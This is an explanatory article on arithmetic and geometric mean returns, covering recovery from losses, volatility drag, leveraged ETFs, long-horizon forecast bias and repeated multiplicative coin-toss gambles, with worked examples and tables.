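# Arithmetic and geometric mean returns: recovering from losses, compounding, and repeated gambles

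## Why does a 40 percent loss need a 66.7 percent gain to recover?

The arithmetic mean return and the geometric mean return are two ways to average a series of percentage gains and losses. The arithmetic mean return is the ordinary average of the percentages. The geometric mean return is the constant percentage that would have produced the same final wealth if earned in every round. It is lower than the arithmetic mean unless all the returns are equal, and it can be negative while the arithmetic mean is positive. The difference affects anyone who invests savings or repeatedly bets a share of a bankroll.

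This question also matters in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) trace two old rules for judging a gamble to Christiaan Huygens, who used the expected change in money, and Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used the expected change in the logarithm of money. The rules disagree about a fair coin that raises wealth by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by 40 percent on tails (the +50/−40 coin, a stock example in this literature). The coin is worth tossing under Huygens's rule but not under Laplace's. This disagreement comes from simple arithmetic about losses.

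### The recovery formula

Someone who has 100 and loses 40 percent is left with 60. Getting back to 100 takes a gain of 40, which is two-thirds of 60, or 66.7 percent. A 40 percent gain on 60 would add only 24, for a total of 84.

In general, losing a fraction L of one's money leaves a fraction 1 − L. Winning back L from that remainder requires a gain of L/(1 − L).

| Loss | What remains of 100 | Gain needed to recover |
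|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90 | 11.1 percent |
| 20 percent | 80 | 25 percent |
| 40 percent | 60 | 66.7 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 | 100 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 | 900 percent |

The required gain exceeds the loss L by L²/(1 − L), which is tiny when L is small. That is probably why people don't learn the rule from everyday experience. In Nova Scotia Securities Commission's *Recovery of an investment loss*, a 5 percent loss on $1,000 needs a 5.26 percent gain, a difference few people would notice. A 50 percent loss needs a 100 percent gain, but according to Morningstar's *What will it take to earn your money back?*, many people instinctively answer 50 percent. A share that falls from £10 to £5 and then gains 50 percent is worth only £7.50. After a total loss, the formula divides by zero and no percentage gain is enough.

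### Growth factors

Successive returns are easier to combine as growth factors than as percentages. A growth factor is the number that multiplies wealth in one round, so a 40 percent loss has a factor of 0.6 and a 40 percent gain has a factor of 1.4. Recovering from a factor of 0.6 takes a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.667, which is a 66.7 percent gain.

The order of gains and losses doesn't change the final amount, because each one multiplies what is there. A 40 percent gain followed by a 40 percent loss takes 100 to 140 and then to 84; the loss followed by the gain takes it to 60 and then to 84. An equal rise and fall of p multiply the starting amount by (1 + p)(1 − p) = 1 − p², which is always below 1, as Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Equal but Opposite Percentage Changes Do Not Cancel* illustrates. Starting from 100, 10 percent each way leaves 99 and 50 percent each way leaves 75. Order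 doesn't matter in longer runs either. *On a game of chance in Marc Elsberg's thriller 'GREED'* (Göll and Hug, 2021) uses a coin that adds 50 percent on heads and subtracts 40 percent on tails. After n tosses with k heads, 100 becomes 100 × 1.5^k × 0.6^(n−k), which depends only on the number of heads and tails.

A Vanguard index fund came close to a 40 percent loss followed by a 40 percent gain. CFA Institute's *The Myth of Volatility Drag (Part 1)* (2015) lists the fund's growth factors as 0.6142 in 2008 and 1.3769 in 2009, a loss of 38.6 percent and then a gain of 37.7 percent. The two returns average about −0.4 percent, but the factors multiply to 0.846, so an investor who held the fund through both years lost more than 15 percent.

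### Two averages of the same returns

For returns r₁ to rₙ, written as decimals, the definitions are:

- arithmetic mean return = (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n
- geometric mean return = [(1 + r₁) × … × (1 + rₙ)]^(1/n) − 1

The arithmetic mean of a 40 percent gain and a 40 percent loss is 0. Their geometric mean is the square root of 1.4 × 0.6, minus 1, or about −8.3 percent. Two successive losses of 8.3 percent take 100 to about 84, the same result as the gain and the loss.

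The arithmetic mean is the right average when an investor starts each year with the same stake instead of letting gains and losses carry over. Wharton's *Geometric Average Versus Arithmetic Average*, a corporate finance handout, gives the example of a fund that gains 100 percent and then loses 50 percent. If an investor leaves $100 in the fund, it grows to $200 and falls back to $100, so the geometric mean return is zero. An investor who starts each year with exactly $100 withdraws $100 after the good year and adds $50 after the bad one. That investor is $50 ahead over two years, or 25 percent a year on $100, which is the arithmetic mean.

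The arithmetic and geometric mean returns can have opposite signs. Murray and Sammon (2026), in *Measuring Longer-Horizon Leveraged ETF Performance*, describe an asset that rises from $100 to $101 one day and falls back to $100 the next, and a fund designed to deliver twice the asset's return each day. The asset returns +1 percent and then −0.9901 percent, so the fund returns +2 percent and then −1.9802 percent. The fund's arithmetic mean return is positive, at 0.0099 percent a day, but its geometric mean return is negative because $100 invested in it becomes $99.98.

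The geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and for two growth factors a and b the proof is one line of algebra:

((a + b)/2)² − ab = ((a − b)/2)²

The right-hand side is a square, so it cannot be negative. Therefore ab is at most the square of the arithmetic mean, and taking square roots gives √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2. The two sides are equal only when a = b, meaning the return is the same in both rounds. With 1.4 and 0.6, the identity gives 1 − 0.84 = 0.16. For a given arithmetic mean, the geometric mean falls further below it as the factors move apart. The inequality also holds for returns, because converting from factors to returns subtracts 1 from both means.

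The result holds for any number of factors and for unequal probabilities. Kevin Woods's *AdaM and GrahaM Play the Stock Market* illustrates it with two people who disagree about a stock that rises 90 percent in half the years and falls 50 percent in the others. Both calculate correctly, but Adam takes the arithmetic mean of the factors, 1.2, and sees a 20 percent gain, while Graham takes the geometric mean, about 0.975, and expects to lose 2.5 percent a year.

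### The scale on which percentage changes add

A 40 percent loss and a 66.7 percent gain are the same size on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithm, written ln, turns multiplication into addition: ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. The logarithm of a growth factor is called the logarithmic return, or log return. It is ln 0.6 = −0.511 for a 40 percent loss and ln 1.667 = +0.511 for a 66.7 percent gain. These add to zero, the logarithm of 1, so the loss and gain together produce no change. A 40 percent gain has a log return of only +0.336, about two-thirds of the log return needed to recover.

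The log returns of +40 and −40 percent sum to −0.174, so their average, which is the growth rate, is −0.087. Converting this average back to a factor gives the geometric mean, 0.917, so the geometric mean is an arithmetic mean taken on the logarithmic scale.

It is easy to make the mistake of subtracting one percentage gain from another. In October 2008 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, stood at 8,451, down from a peak of 14,165 a year earlier. MPR News' *The climb back is farther than the plunge* (2008) correctly calculated that the index needed to rise about 68 percent to recover. After the market jumped 11 percent in a day, the article subtracted 11 from 68 and reported that 57 percent was left. The right answer was 51 percent, because 1.676 divided by 1.11 is 1.51. Log returns, unlike percentages, can be subtracted, so 0.516 less 0.104 gives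 0.412, the logarithm of 1.51.

Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, showed that only a logarithmic scale makes successive relative changes add up. The problem that motivated them was that a good costing 250 marks is 25 percent more expensive than one costing 200, while the cheaper good is only 20 percent cheaper. They wanted a measure H of relative change that depends only on the ratio of the two values and adds up over successive changes. Successive ratios multiply, so H must satisfy H(pq) = H(p) + H(q), and the only continuous functions that do are multiples of the logarithm. Requiring H to agree with ordinary percentages for very small changes fixes the multiple at 1, so H is the natural logarithm, ln.

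They hoped that log-percentages would gradually replace ordinary percentages. Thirty-seven years later, Cole and Altman (2017) were still making the case to doctors in *Percentage differences, symmetry, and natural logarithms*. In their example, men are on average 8.4 percent taller than women and women are 7.7 percent shorter than men, but the logarithmic difference is 8.04 percent in either direction.

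Log returns add over time but not across holdings, so portfolio work uses ordinary returns, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains. If an investor puts 50 into an asset that gains 40 percent and 50 into one that loses 40 percent, the portfolio ends at 70 + 30 = 100. Its return is zero, the arithmetic mean of the two returns. Averaging the two log returns would wrongly suggest a loss.

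### Expected value and the median

One way to summarize a gamble is by its expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. One toss of the +50/−40 coin turns 100 into 150 or 60 with equal probability, so the expected value is 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 60 = 105.

The median is the middle outcome when the possible results are ranked. Starting with 100 and betting everything on each of two tosses gives 225, 90, 90 or 36, each with probability one quarter. The expected value is 110.25 and the median is 90. *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics* (Wheeler, 2025) compares this bet with an investment that pays a certain 5 percent a round. The investment also reaches 110.25 after two rounds, and it beats the coin in three of the four cases. The expected values are equal only because the coin reaches 225 in the fourth.

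In Elsberg's thriller, a stranger in a Berlin bar offers a bet on this coin. Each player starts with a score of 100, and anyone whose score is above 100 after a hundred tosses gets back double the stake. The customers average 150 and 60, conclude that they gain 5 percent a round, and join in. Göll and Hug point out that the expected score does grow at 5 percent a round. But the payout depends only on whether the actual score ends above 100, so an enormous score pays no more than 101. Even with two tosses, a player would finish above 100 just one time in four.

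### Additive and multiplicative gambles

Whether the median diverges from the expected value depends on how the rounds combine. In an additive gamble the gains and losses are fixed sums, while in a multiplicative gamble they are proportions of current wealth. The table shows how a starting wealth of 100 changes over two tosses of each kind. The additive coin pays 50 on heads and loses 40 on tails, so the first toss gives the same results in both columns.

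| Two tosses, starting from 100 | Additive (+50 or −40) | Multiplicative (×1.5 or ×0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 200 | 225 |
| Heads, tails | 110 | 90 |
| Tails, heads | 110 | 90 |
| Tails, tails | 20 | 36 |
| Expected value | 110 | 110.25 |
| Median | 110 | 90 |

The multiplicative coin does better after two wins, because the second win is on a larger sum, and after two losses, because the second loss is on a smaller one. It does worse after one win and one loss, which happens in half of all cases.

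The same coin can produce a multiplicative or an additive gamble, depending on whether the bets are made in sequence or side by side. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) compares repeated bets with many separate, simultaneous ones, using a coin that gains 50 percent on heads and loses 40 percent on tails. Someone who puts 100 on each of two coins at once and gets one head and one tail collects 150 + 60 = 210 on an outlay of 200. The same head and tail in sequence turn 100 into 90.

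Peters and Gell-Mann think the multiplicative model usually describes real wealth better than the additive one. In the additive model, a millionaire and a pauper have the same chance of gaining $10,000, whereas in the multiplicative model they have the same chance of gaining 1 percent. They accept the additive model as a fair approximation when the stakes are very small compared with what the player owns, as in a friendly game of dice.

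### Does the asymmetry make a fair gamble a losing one?

A fair coin that pays plus or minus 40 percent breaks even on average, even though a 40 percent loss needs a 66.7 percent gain to recover. One toss turns 100 into 140 or 60, which average 100. Two tosses give 196, 84, 84 or 36, which also average 100. Jacquier, Kane and Marcus, in *Geometric or Arithmetic Mean*, state the general rule that an unbiased forecast of final wealth compounds the starting sum at the arithmetic mean return. Here that mean is zero, so the expected change is zero however many independent tosses follow. The median does fall, to 84 after two tosses, because three of the four equally likely outcomes are losses. The single gain of 96 offsets those losses, which total 96.

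The asymmetry in the recovery formula comes from the choice of unit. The Dow's climb back was exactly as long as its plunge, despite the MPR headline. Each was 5,714 points, or 0.516 in logarithms. The percentages differ because the fall is a fraction of 14,165 and the recovery a fraction of 8,451. *On Absolute and Relative Change* (Brauen, Erpf and Wasem, 2020) constructs a family of measures ranging from absolute change to the logarithm. A fall and the matching recovery cancel in all of these measures, which do not include the ordinary percentage. The formula does not indicate how likely a recovery is, which depends on the investment.

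A bet on a fair coin can therefore be even in expected value or in geometric mean return. If the bet gains or loses 40 percent, its expected value is zero and its geometric mean return is −8.3 percent. If it loses 40 percent or gains 66.7 percent, its geometric mean return is zero and its expected value is a gain of 13.3 percent per toss. No bet with two different outcomes can be even in both senses, because its geometric mean return is always lower than its arithmetic mean return.

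## How much growth does variability cost?

Volatility drag is the amount by which the geometric mean return falls below the arithmetic mean return. Half the variance of the returns is a simple estimate of this drag. Variance is the average squared distance of the returns from their arithmetic mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, which investors call volatility.

The +50/−40 coin has an arithmetic mean return of 5 percent, and both outcomes lie 45 points away from it. The variance is therefore 0.45², or 0.2025. Subtracting half the variance, 10.1 percent, from the arithmetic mean gives −5.1 percent. The exact geometric mean return, √(1.5 × 0.6) − 1, is also −5.1 percent.

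### Where the half comes from

The growth rate is the average of ln(1 + r), where r is the return in one round. For returns between −100 and +100 percent, the logarithm expands into a series:

ln(1 + r) = r − r²/2 + r³/3 − …

The first term treats gains and losses alike. The second is negative whichever way wealth moves, so a gain adds less to the logarithm than an equal loss takes away. Write m for the arithmetic mean return and σ² for the variance. The average of r is m and the average of r² is σ² + m². Dropping the cubic and later terms gives:

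growth rate ≈ m − σ²/2 − m²/2

Turning the growth rate back into a percentage return means exponentiating it and subtracting 1, and this adds back about m²/2. The two m² terms cancel:

geometric mean return ≈ m − σ²/2

The drag is proportional to the square of volatility, so doubling volatility quadruples the drag. In *Variance Tax*, Dubach applies this rule to $100 invested for 30 years at an arithmetic mean return of 10 percent a year. The money grows to $1,745 with no volatility, $1,280 with volatility of 15 percent and $498 with volatility of 30 percent. With volatility of 50 percent, the investor loses more than half of the original $100.

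The rule becomes exact in geometric Brownian motion, the standard textbook model of share prices, in which the price moves continuously in tiny random steps. Over a short interval dt, the return has mean μ dt and variance σ² dt. The terms the rule drops shrink with the square of dt or faster, so they vanish as the steps get smaller, and the growth rate is exactly μ − σ²/2. Median wealth grows at this rate, while expected wealth grows at the rate μ. With μ at 10 percent and σ at 20 percent, the median grows at 8 percent. After 30 years, the expected value is 20.1 times the starting sum and the median is 11.0 times.

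### How accurate is the rule?

| Even-odds bet | Arithmetic mean | Half the variance | Estimated geometric mean | Exact geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +40 or −40 percent | 0 | 8.0 | −8.0 | −8.3 |
| +50 or −40 percent | 5 | 10.1 | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| +70 or −60 percent | 5 | 21.1 | −16.1 | −17.5 |

The rule's estimate for the +50/−40 coin is accurate partly by luck. The rule measures the coin's swings against a factor of 1 instead of their average of 1.05, which makes the estimated drag about half a point too large. It also leaves out the later terms of the series, which makes the estimated drag about half a point too small. For an even-odds bet, these errors nearly cancel when the arithmetic mean is about a quarter of the variance. A quarter of this coin's variance of 0.2025 is 0.0506, and its mean is 0.05. The +70/−60 coin has the same mean but about twice the variance, so the error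 from the omitted terms is larger than the other error, and the rule understates the loss by 1.4 points.

The rule is less accurate for lopsided bets. Suppose a bet gains 20 percent four times in five and loses 80 percent the fifth time. Its arithmetic mean is zero and its standard deviation is 40 percent, the same as for the ±40 coin, so the rule again gives −8.0 percent. The actual geometric mean return is −16.1 percent. The reverse bet, which loses 20 percent four times in five and gains 80 percent the fifth time, has a geometric mean return of −5.9 percent. Both bets have the same variance because squaring removes the sign. The cubic term keeps the sign, so including it lowers the estimate for bets with rare large losses and raises it for bets with rare large gains.

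The half-variance rule fails when a total loss is possible. *Geometric Mean Maximization* (Estrada, 2010) gives the example of an investment with even chances of a 200 percent gain and a 100 percent loss. The rule estimates its geometric mean return at −62.5 percent, but the true figure is −100 percent, because a single loss wipes out everything accumulated before it.

Actual monthly returns are usually small enough that none of this matters. Estrada tested a slightly finer version of the rule, which measures the variance relative to the average growth factor, on stock markets up to June 2008. The error averaged 0.003 percentage points a month across 22 developed markets and 0.026 points across 26 emerging ones. Poland, where the monthly standard deviation was 14.5 percent, had the largest error, 0.136 points a month, or more than 1.5 points a year. In the emerging markets, adding the cubic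 term alone raised the average error slightly, to 0.030 points, but adding the fourth-order term as well cut it to 0.013.

### What US stocks have earned

The standard deviation of annual US stock returns has been close to 20 percent, so the rule implies a drag of about two points a year. NYU Stern's *Annual Returns on Stock, T.Bonds and T.Bills* lists the annual return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, including dividends, from 1928 to 2018. The arithmetic mean of the 91 returns is 11.36 percent, but $100 grew to $382,850, a compound return of 9.49 percent a year.

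Annual figures for the whole US stock market from the website Total Real Returns can extend the series to the end of 2025. This combines two indexes, but their returns differed by less than one percentage point in both 2017 and 2018.

| Series | Arithmetic mean | Standard deviation | Estimated compound return | Actual compound return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Stern, 1928–2018 | 11.36 | 19.5 | 9.46 | 9.49 |
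| The same, extended to 2025 | 11.82 | 19.3 | 9.95 | 9.98 |
| Moontower Meta's *Geometric vs Arithmetic Mean In The Wild*, 97 years | 12.01 | 19.8 | 10.05 | 10.12 |

The last row gives an arithmetic average of 12.0 percent and a compound average of 10.1 percent, which Moontower Meta labels as covering 1926 to 2023. The compound figure matches growth from $100 to $1,151,937 over 97 years, which is 10.12 percent a year. But 1926 to 2023 is 98 calendar years, and the tabulation counts only 97 (71 rising and 26 falling), so one year is missing. The missing year hardly affects the drag, which is 1.9 points here and 1.8 or 1.9 in the other two rows.

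A gap of under two points a year makes a large difference over a lifetime or more. In the extended series, $100 invested at the start of 1928 grew to about $1.12 million by the end of 2025. At a steady 11.82 percent a year, it would have reached $5.7 million. Over a slightly longer span, from the end of 1926 to 25 November 2026, Total Real Returns puts the compound return at 10.19 percent a year.

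### Funds that multiply daily returns

Volatility drag is easy to see in leveraged exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and use borrowed money or derivatives to deliver a fixed multiple of an index's return each day. The twofold fund in the previous section lost two cents on $100 when its asset rose 1 percent and fell back. Larger moves cost far more. If an index rises 10 percent and then falls 9.09 percent, back to its start, a twofold fund goes from $100 to $120 and then to $98.18, a loss of 1.8 percent.

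If the index rises by a fraction x and then returns to its starting level, a fund with multiple L loses exactly L(L − 1)x²/(1 + x) of its value. A threefold fund would lose 5.5 percent in this example. A fund that delivers the opposite of the index's return (L = −1) would lose 1.8 percent, the same as the twofold fund.

The half-variance rule gives the same factor, L(L − 1), for long runs of small moves. If the index has mean return μ and volatility σ, it grows at μ − σ²/2. The fund has mean return Lμ and volatility Lσ, so before costs it grows at Lμ − L²σ²/2, which is L(L − 1)σ²/2 less than L times the index's growth rate. The shortfall is σ² for a twofold fund and 3σ² for a threefold one.

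Real funds follow the formula closely. Murray and Sammon (2026), in *The Costs and Benefits of Leveraged ETFs*, studied American funds from 2006 to September 2025. They regressed funds' average log returns on the predicted drag and on the return of the asset each fund tracks. A coefficient of −1 on the drag would mean that each extra point of predicted drag lowers a fund's return by one point. The estimates ranged from −0.86 to −0.92 for 2011 to early 2020 and from −0.92 to −1.01 for the years since.

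The drag depends heavily on what the fund tracks. In 2025 the daily volatility of the assets that leveraged index funds track averaged 1.35 percent, and Murray and Sammon calculate that this costs a twofold fund 4.5 percent a year. For funds that track a single company's shares, daily volatility averaged 3.71 percent and the cost was 29.3 percent.

They also calculate how much an asset must rise in a year for a twofold fund to match it after fees and borrowing costs: 8.4 percent if daily volatility is 1 percent, 16.9 percent if it is 2 percent, and 98.4 percent if it is 5 percent. Among funds with at least three years of history, 19 of the 27 tracking assets with daily volatility below 1.5 percent beat the asset itself, but none of the 17 tracking assets with volatility above 2 percent did.

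None of this made leveraged index funds a bad investment in those years. Investors in them gained $107.6 billion, against $61.1 billion had they put the same money into the unleveraged indexes on the same days. The drag was real, but a strong and fairly calm market more than paid for it. (How much leverage an investor should choose is a question about stakes, which a later section takes up.)

### When a fund beats its multiple

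A leveraged fund can also return more than its multiple of the index. If the index gains 10 percent on each of two days, it is up 21 percent. A fund that doubles the index's daily return gains 20 percent each day and is up 44 percent, more than twice as much. The same happens in a steady fall, where the fund loses less than twice what the index loses, because returns compound and each loss is taken from a smaller sum.

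Hsieh, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Compounding Effects in Leveraged ETFs*, measured this difference in six periods. They subtracted the multiple of the index fund's total return from the leveraged fund's total return, so a positive number means the leveraged fund did better than that multiple. The table gives their results, in percentage points, for a twofold fund and an inverse fund on the S&P 500.

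| Period | Twofold fund | Inverse fund |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 to March 2009, financial crisis | +14.5 | −5.0 |
| April 2009 to March 2013, recovery | +46.7 | +50.0 |
| February 2014 to September 2015, sideways market | −4.3 | −1.8 |
| February to March 2020, pandemic crash | −1.5 | −3.9 |
| April 2020 to December 2021, recovery | +66.6 | +45.1 |
| 2022, falling market | −2.4 | −0.2 |

The two long recoveries favoured both funds, and the sideways market hurt both. Hsieh and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which the expected difference rises when daily returns tend to continue and falls when they tend to reverse. Their explanation fits the falling markets less well. A trend should help an inverse fund too, but the inverse fund missed its multiple in the financial crisis, in the 2020 crash and in 2022.

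Some of the outperformance comes from using twice the index's total return as the benchmark. The S&P 500 lost more than half its value in the financial crisis, and no fund can lose twice that. Compounding also makes the benchmark easier to beat in a rising market. When the index gained 10 percent twice, its total return was 21 percent, and the twofold fund's 44 percent beat twice that, or 42 percent. But the fund still fell short of doubling the index's growth rate, which would mean squaring the index's growth factor of 1.21 to get 1.464, compared with the fund's 1.44.

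A twofold fund's growth rate cannot exceed twice its index's, even before costs, because (1 + r)² is always at least 1 + 2r. Murray and Sammon can find a drag without reversals while Hsieh and colleagues find funds that beat their multiple in trends because they compare the funds with different targets.

A theorem in the same paper by Hsieh and colleagues bears directly on what the drag is. Suppose daily returns are independent, meaning that one day's return carries no information about the next, and have mean μ. Over n days, the expected gap between a fund's total return and β times the index's, before costs, is:

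[(1 + βμ)ⁿ − 1] − β[(1 + μ)ⁿ − 1]

Volatility does not reduce the expected wealth of a twofold fund. The fund's expected return is never less than twice the index's, and the gap does not depend on volatility. If the index's mean daily return is 0.04 percent, the gap is about 1.1 percentage points over a 252-day trading year.

### Is the drag a real loss?

Some writers conclude that volatility drag does not exist. CFA Institute's *The Myth of Volatility Drag (Part 2)* (2018) argues that the word "drag" suggests a force pulling returns down, when there is only a mathematical relation between two averages. The gap between them could equally be called "volatility inflation", because variability raises the arithmetic mean above the geometric. The article describes four funds that all compound at 5 percent for ten years and end with the same amount of money, although three are more volatile than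 the first. Dubach disagrees and calls the gap a tax.

Most readers who commented on the article rejected its conclusion. David Harper replied that investors care about how much money they end up with, which depends on the compound return. Matt Crouse called the objection more philosophical than practical, since nobody disputes the mathematics. William Gilmore took the other side in a comment on the first part of the CFA Institute article, arguing that greater volatility should not reduce expected geometric growth if one models returns with a suitable distribution.

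The disagreement is mostly about what to hold fixed when volatility changes. The table compares the previous section's ±40 percent and +66.7/−40 percent bets with not betting, over ten rounds starting from 100.

| Bet | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Expected value after ten rounds | Median after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| +40 or −40 percent | 0 | −8.3 percent | 100 | 42 |
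| +66.7 or −40 percent | 13.3 percent | 0 | 350 | 100 |

When the arithmetic mean is held at zero, more variability lowers the median but doesn't change the expected value. Holding the geometric mean at zero instead keeps the median the same, and more variability then raises the expected value. The four funds in the CFA Institute article all have the same geometric mean, so comparing them could not have shown any drag from variability. Gilmore's position likewise requires the growth rate to stay fixed as volatility rises.

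A fee of 8.3 percent a round would reduce the median to 42 after ten rounds, just as the ±40 bet does. But the fee would also reduce the expected value to 42, because the money would go to somebody else. The bet leaves the expected value unchanged and moves wealth from the many middling outcomes to a few very good ones. Only 17 percent of players finish the ten rounds with more than 100, and the other 83 percent lose money. The name "variance tax" is therefore misleading if it suggests that money leaves the system.

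Moontower Meta simulated the same effect with returns similar to the stock market's, using 10,000 runs of 97 years each, a mean annual return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 19.8 percent. An initial $100 grew to a mean of about $5.95 million and a median of about $1.2 million, with fewer than one run in five reaching the mean.

It often makes sense to hold the arithmetic mean fixed when measuring how much volatility reduces growth. A leveraged fund's mean daily return is tied by design to that of its index, so extra volatility in the index reduces the fund's growth. The comparison also suits an investor choosing between two assets with the same expected annual return. But a volatile asset might have had a lower arithmetic mean if it had been calmer, since investors may demand a higher return for bearing risk. We can't tell from past returns alone what it would have earned.

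Even writers who accept that variability reduces growth can exaggerate the effect. Dubach describes a portfolio that gains 60 percent one year and loses 40 percent the next, and reports a 14-point gap between the average return of +10 percent and the final result of −4 percent. This compares an annual average with a two-year total. The compound return is −2.0 percent a year, so the gap is 12 points.

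### Which mean belongs in a forecast?

Expected wealth, the average over all savers, compounds at the arithmetic mean return. This is because the expected value of a product of independent growth factors equals the product of their expected values. Applying the rule requires knowing the mean exactly. Median wealth, which is what a typical saver ends up with, compounds at the geometric mean return instead.

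Nobody knows the true mean of an investment's returns, and estimating it from history biases forecasts of long-term growth upward. Suppose the true mean return is 10 percent a year, and an analyst's data are equally likely to suggest 6 percent or 14 percent, so the estimate is right on average. Over 40 years, $1 grows to $45 at 10 percent, $10 at 6 percent, and $189 at 14 percent. The analyst's two possible forecasts average almost $100, more than twice the correct figure, because compounding makes the high forecast too high by more than it makes the low one too low.

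Jacquier and colleagues derive the size of this bias. They assume that yearly log returns are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean g and standard deviation σ. In that case g is the growth rate, and compounding at a = g + σ²/2 gives expected wealth. An estimate of g from T years of data has a standard error, or typical size of error, of σ/√T. Over a horizon of H years that error is multiplied by H, so the forecast gains extra variance of σ²H²/T. By the same half-variance logic as before, the expected forecast is too high by a factor of:

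e^(σ²H²/2T)

The bias grows with the square of the horizon. With 20 percent volatility and 30 years of data, a 10-year forecast is on average 7 percent too high, and a 40-year forecast is on average 2.9 times what it should be. With 76 years of data, the 40-year forecast is still about 1.5 times what it should be.

The remedy is to lower the compounding rate by σ²H/2T. Since σ²/2 is the gap between a and g, this amounts to a weighted average of the two rates:

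rate = (1 − H/T) × a + (H/T) × g

The correct rate for a forecast is a weighted average of the arithmetic and geometric rates, where the weight on the geometric rate is the forecast horizon divided by the length of the sample. The arithmetic rate is almost exactly right for a forecast of next year, and the geometric rate is right when the horizon equals the sample length. At longer horizons, the weight on the arithmetic rate is negative and the correct rate is lower than both.

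*Unbiased Estimates of Long-Run Expected Rates of Return* (Marshall Blume, 1974) had already pointed out the bias. Blume's correction also combines the two means, but it averages their forecasts of final wealth instead of the rates. It is approximate because it assumes that ordinary returns are normally distributed. Jacquier and colleagues get an exact formula by working with logarithms.

A forecast is easy to check when its horizon is as long as the sample. Compounding the geometric mean of 76 years of returns over 76 years reproduces the growth that actually took place. Compounding the higher arithmetic mean over the next 76 years therefore predicts faster growth than investors had over the past 76, without any evidence that the future will be better.

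A 40-year forecast from the extended US series, with its 98 years of returns, goes as follows:

1. Convert both means to log rates. The arithmetic mean of 11.82 percent becomes ln 1.1182 = 0.1117, and the geometric mean of 9.98 percent becomes ln 1.0998 = 0.0952.
2. Divide the horizon by the sample length: 40/98 = 0.41.
3. Weight the rates: 0.59 × 0.1117 + 0.41 × 0.0952 = 0.1050.
4. Multiply by 40 years and exponentiate: e^4.20 is about 67.

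A $1,000 investment has a forecast expected value of about $67,000. Compounding would give $87,000 at the arithmetic mean return and $45,000 at the geometric mean return. All three figures are before inflation, taxes and fees.

The correction is much larger when the history is short. For an index of emerging markets with only 13.6 years of data, Jacquier and colleagues find that $1 compounded at the arithmetic rate for 40 years becomes $85.70, while the unbiased forecast is $2.70. For British shares, with 201 years of data, the arithmetic rate is 3.7 percent and the corrected rate is 3.4 percent. But a long record helps only if the distant past resembles the future. German shares had an estimated growth rate of 1.9 percent over 145 years but 8.0 percent over the last 52, and no formula can determine which rate better predicts future growth.

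Some actuaries object to any use of the arithmetic mean. An article from the Society of Actuaries (2011) notes that $1 in small-company American stocks grew to $15,091 between 1926 and 2007, or 12.45 percent a year compounded, yet academics often use the higher arithmetic mean as their estimate for the following year. The academics are right about expected value for a single year, because the correction is negligible over so short a horizon. The objection has more force when someone compounds the estimate over decades.

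When prices follow a random walk, measuring returns more often does not change the total drag. Measuring daily instead of weekly divides the variance per period by five but multiplies the number of periods by five. Murray and Sammon use the same reasoning to show that a leveraged fund would not escape the drag by resetting its leverage less often. A sequel from the Society of Actuaries (2012) argues that measuring wealth more and more often brings the arithmetic mean down to the geometric mean, which is true of wealth that grows smoothly but not of prices that follow a random walk.

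The choice of mean often matters less than the uncertainty in either one. Damodaran, who compiles the NYU Stern series, estimates the extra return on American stocks over 97 years at 7.00 percent a year by the arithmetic mean and 5.44 percent by the geometric mean. The standard error is 2.12 percentage points, so the estimate could be off by about four points in either direction, more than twice the gap between the two means.

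## What happens when a favourable gamble is repeated many times?

Someone who keeps staking everything on a coin toss that gains 50 percent or loses 40 percent will almost certainly lose nearly all of it, even though the expected value grows by 5 percent with every toss. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the original stake, so only one of them is a gain.

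Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, use the same coin and point out that the chance of being ahead shrinks towards zero as the tosses continue. The decline is uneven at first, and the chance returns to one in two after three, five and seven tosses, because in runs that short a single extra head is enough to put the player ahead. After nine tosses it is not enough, since five heads and four tails leave the player with 0.98 of the starting stake.

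### One hundred tosses

With 50 heads and 50 tails, a stake of 1 shrinks to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. This is the median outcome, so someone who starts with 10,000 typically ends with about 52. The expected value is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake.

Replacing one tail with a head multiplies the final wealth by 1.5/0.6 = 2.5, so a few extra heads make an enormous difference. To be ahead after 100 tosses, a player with k heads needs

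k × ln 1.5 > (100 − k) × 0.511

where 0.511 is the size of ln 0.6. This gives k > 55.7. A player with 55 heads has half the original stake, and a player with 56 has 1.26 times the stake. The chance of at least 56 heads is 13.6 percent. The customers in Elsberg's thriller, who get back double their stake if they finish ahead, can therefore expect to recover only about 27 cents of every euro.

Finishing above the expected value takes 62 heads, which happens about once in a hundred runs.

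| Tosses | Expected value | Median | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 25 percent |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 38 percent |
| 50 | 11.5 | 0.072 | 24 percent |
| 100 | 131 | 0.005 | 13.6 percent |
| 200 | 17,300 | 0.00003 | 5.2 percent |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 0.014 percent |

Other gambles behave like the coin. *Lecture 4*, a set of physics notes (Young, 2009), describes a stock that doubles in a year with probability 3/8 and halves with probability 5/8. Its expected growth factor is 17/16, a gain of 6.25 percent a year. After 30 years the expected value is 6.2 times the investment, but an investor has a one in 39 chance of doing at least that well and a one in nine chance of at least breaking even. The median investor has 1/256 of the original sum. For a stock that either doubles or halves, expected wealth grows while typical wealth shrinks whenever the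 probability of doubling is between one third and one half.

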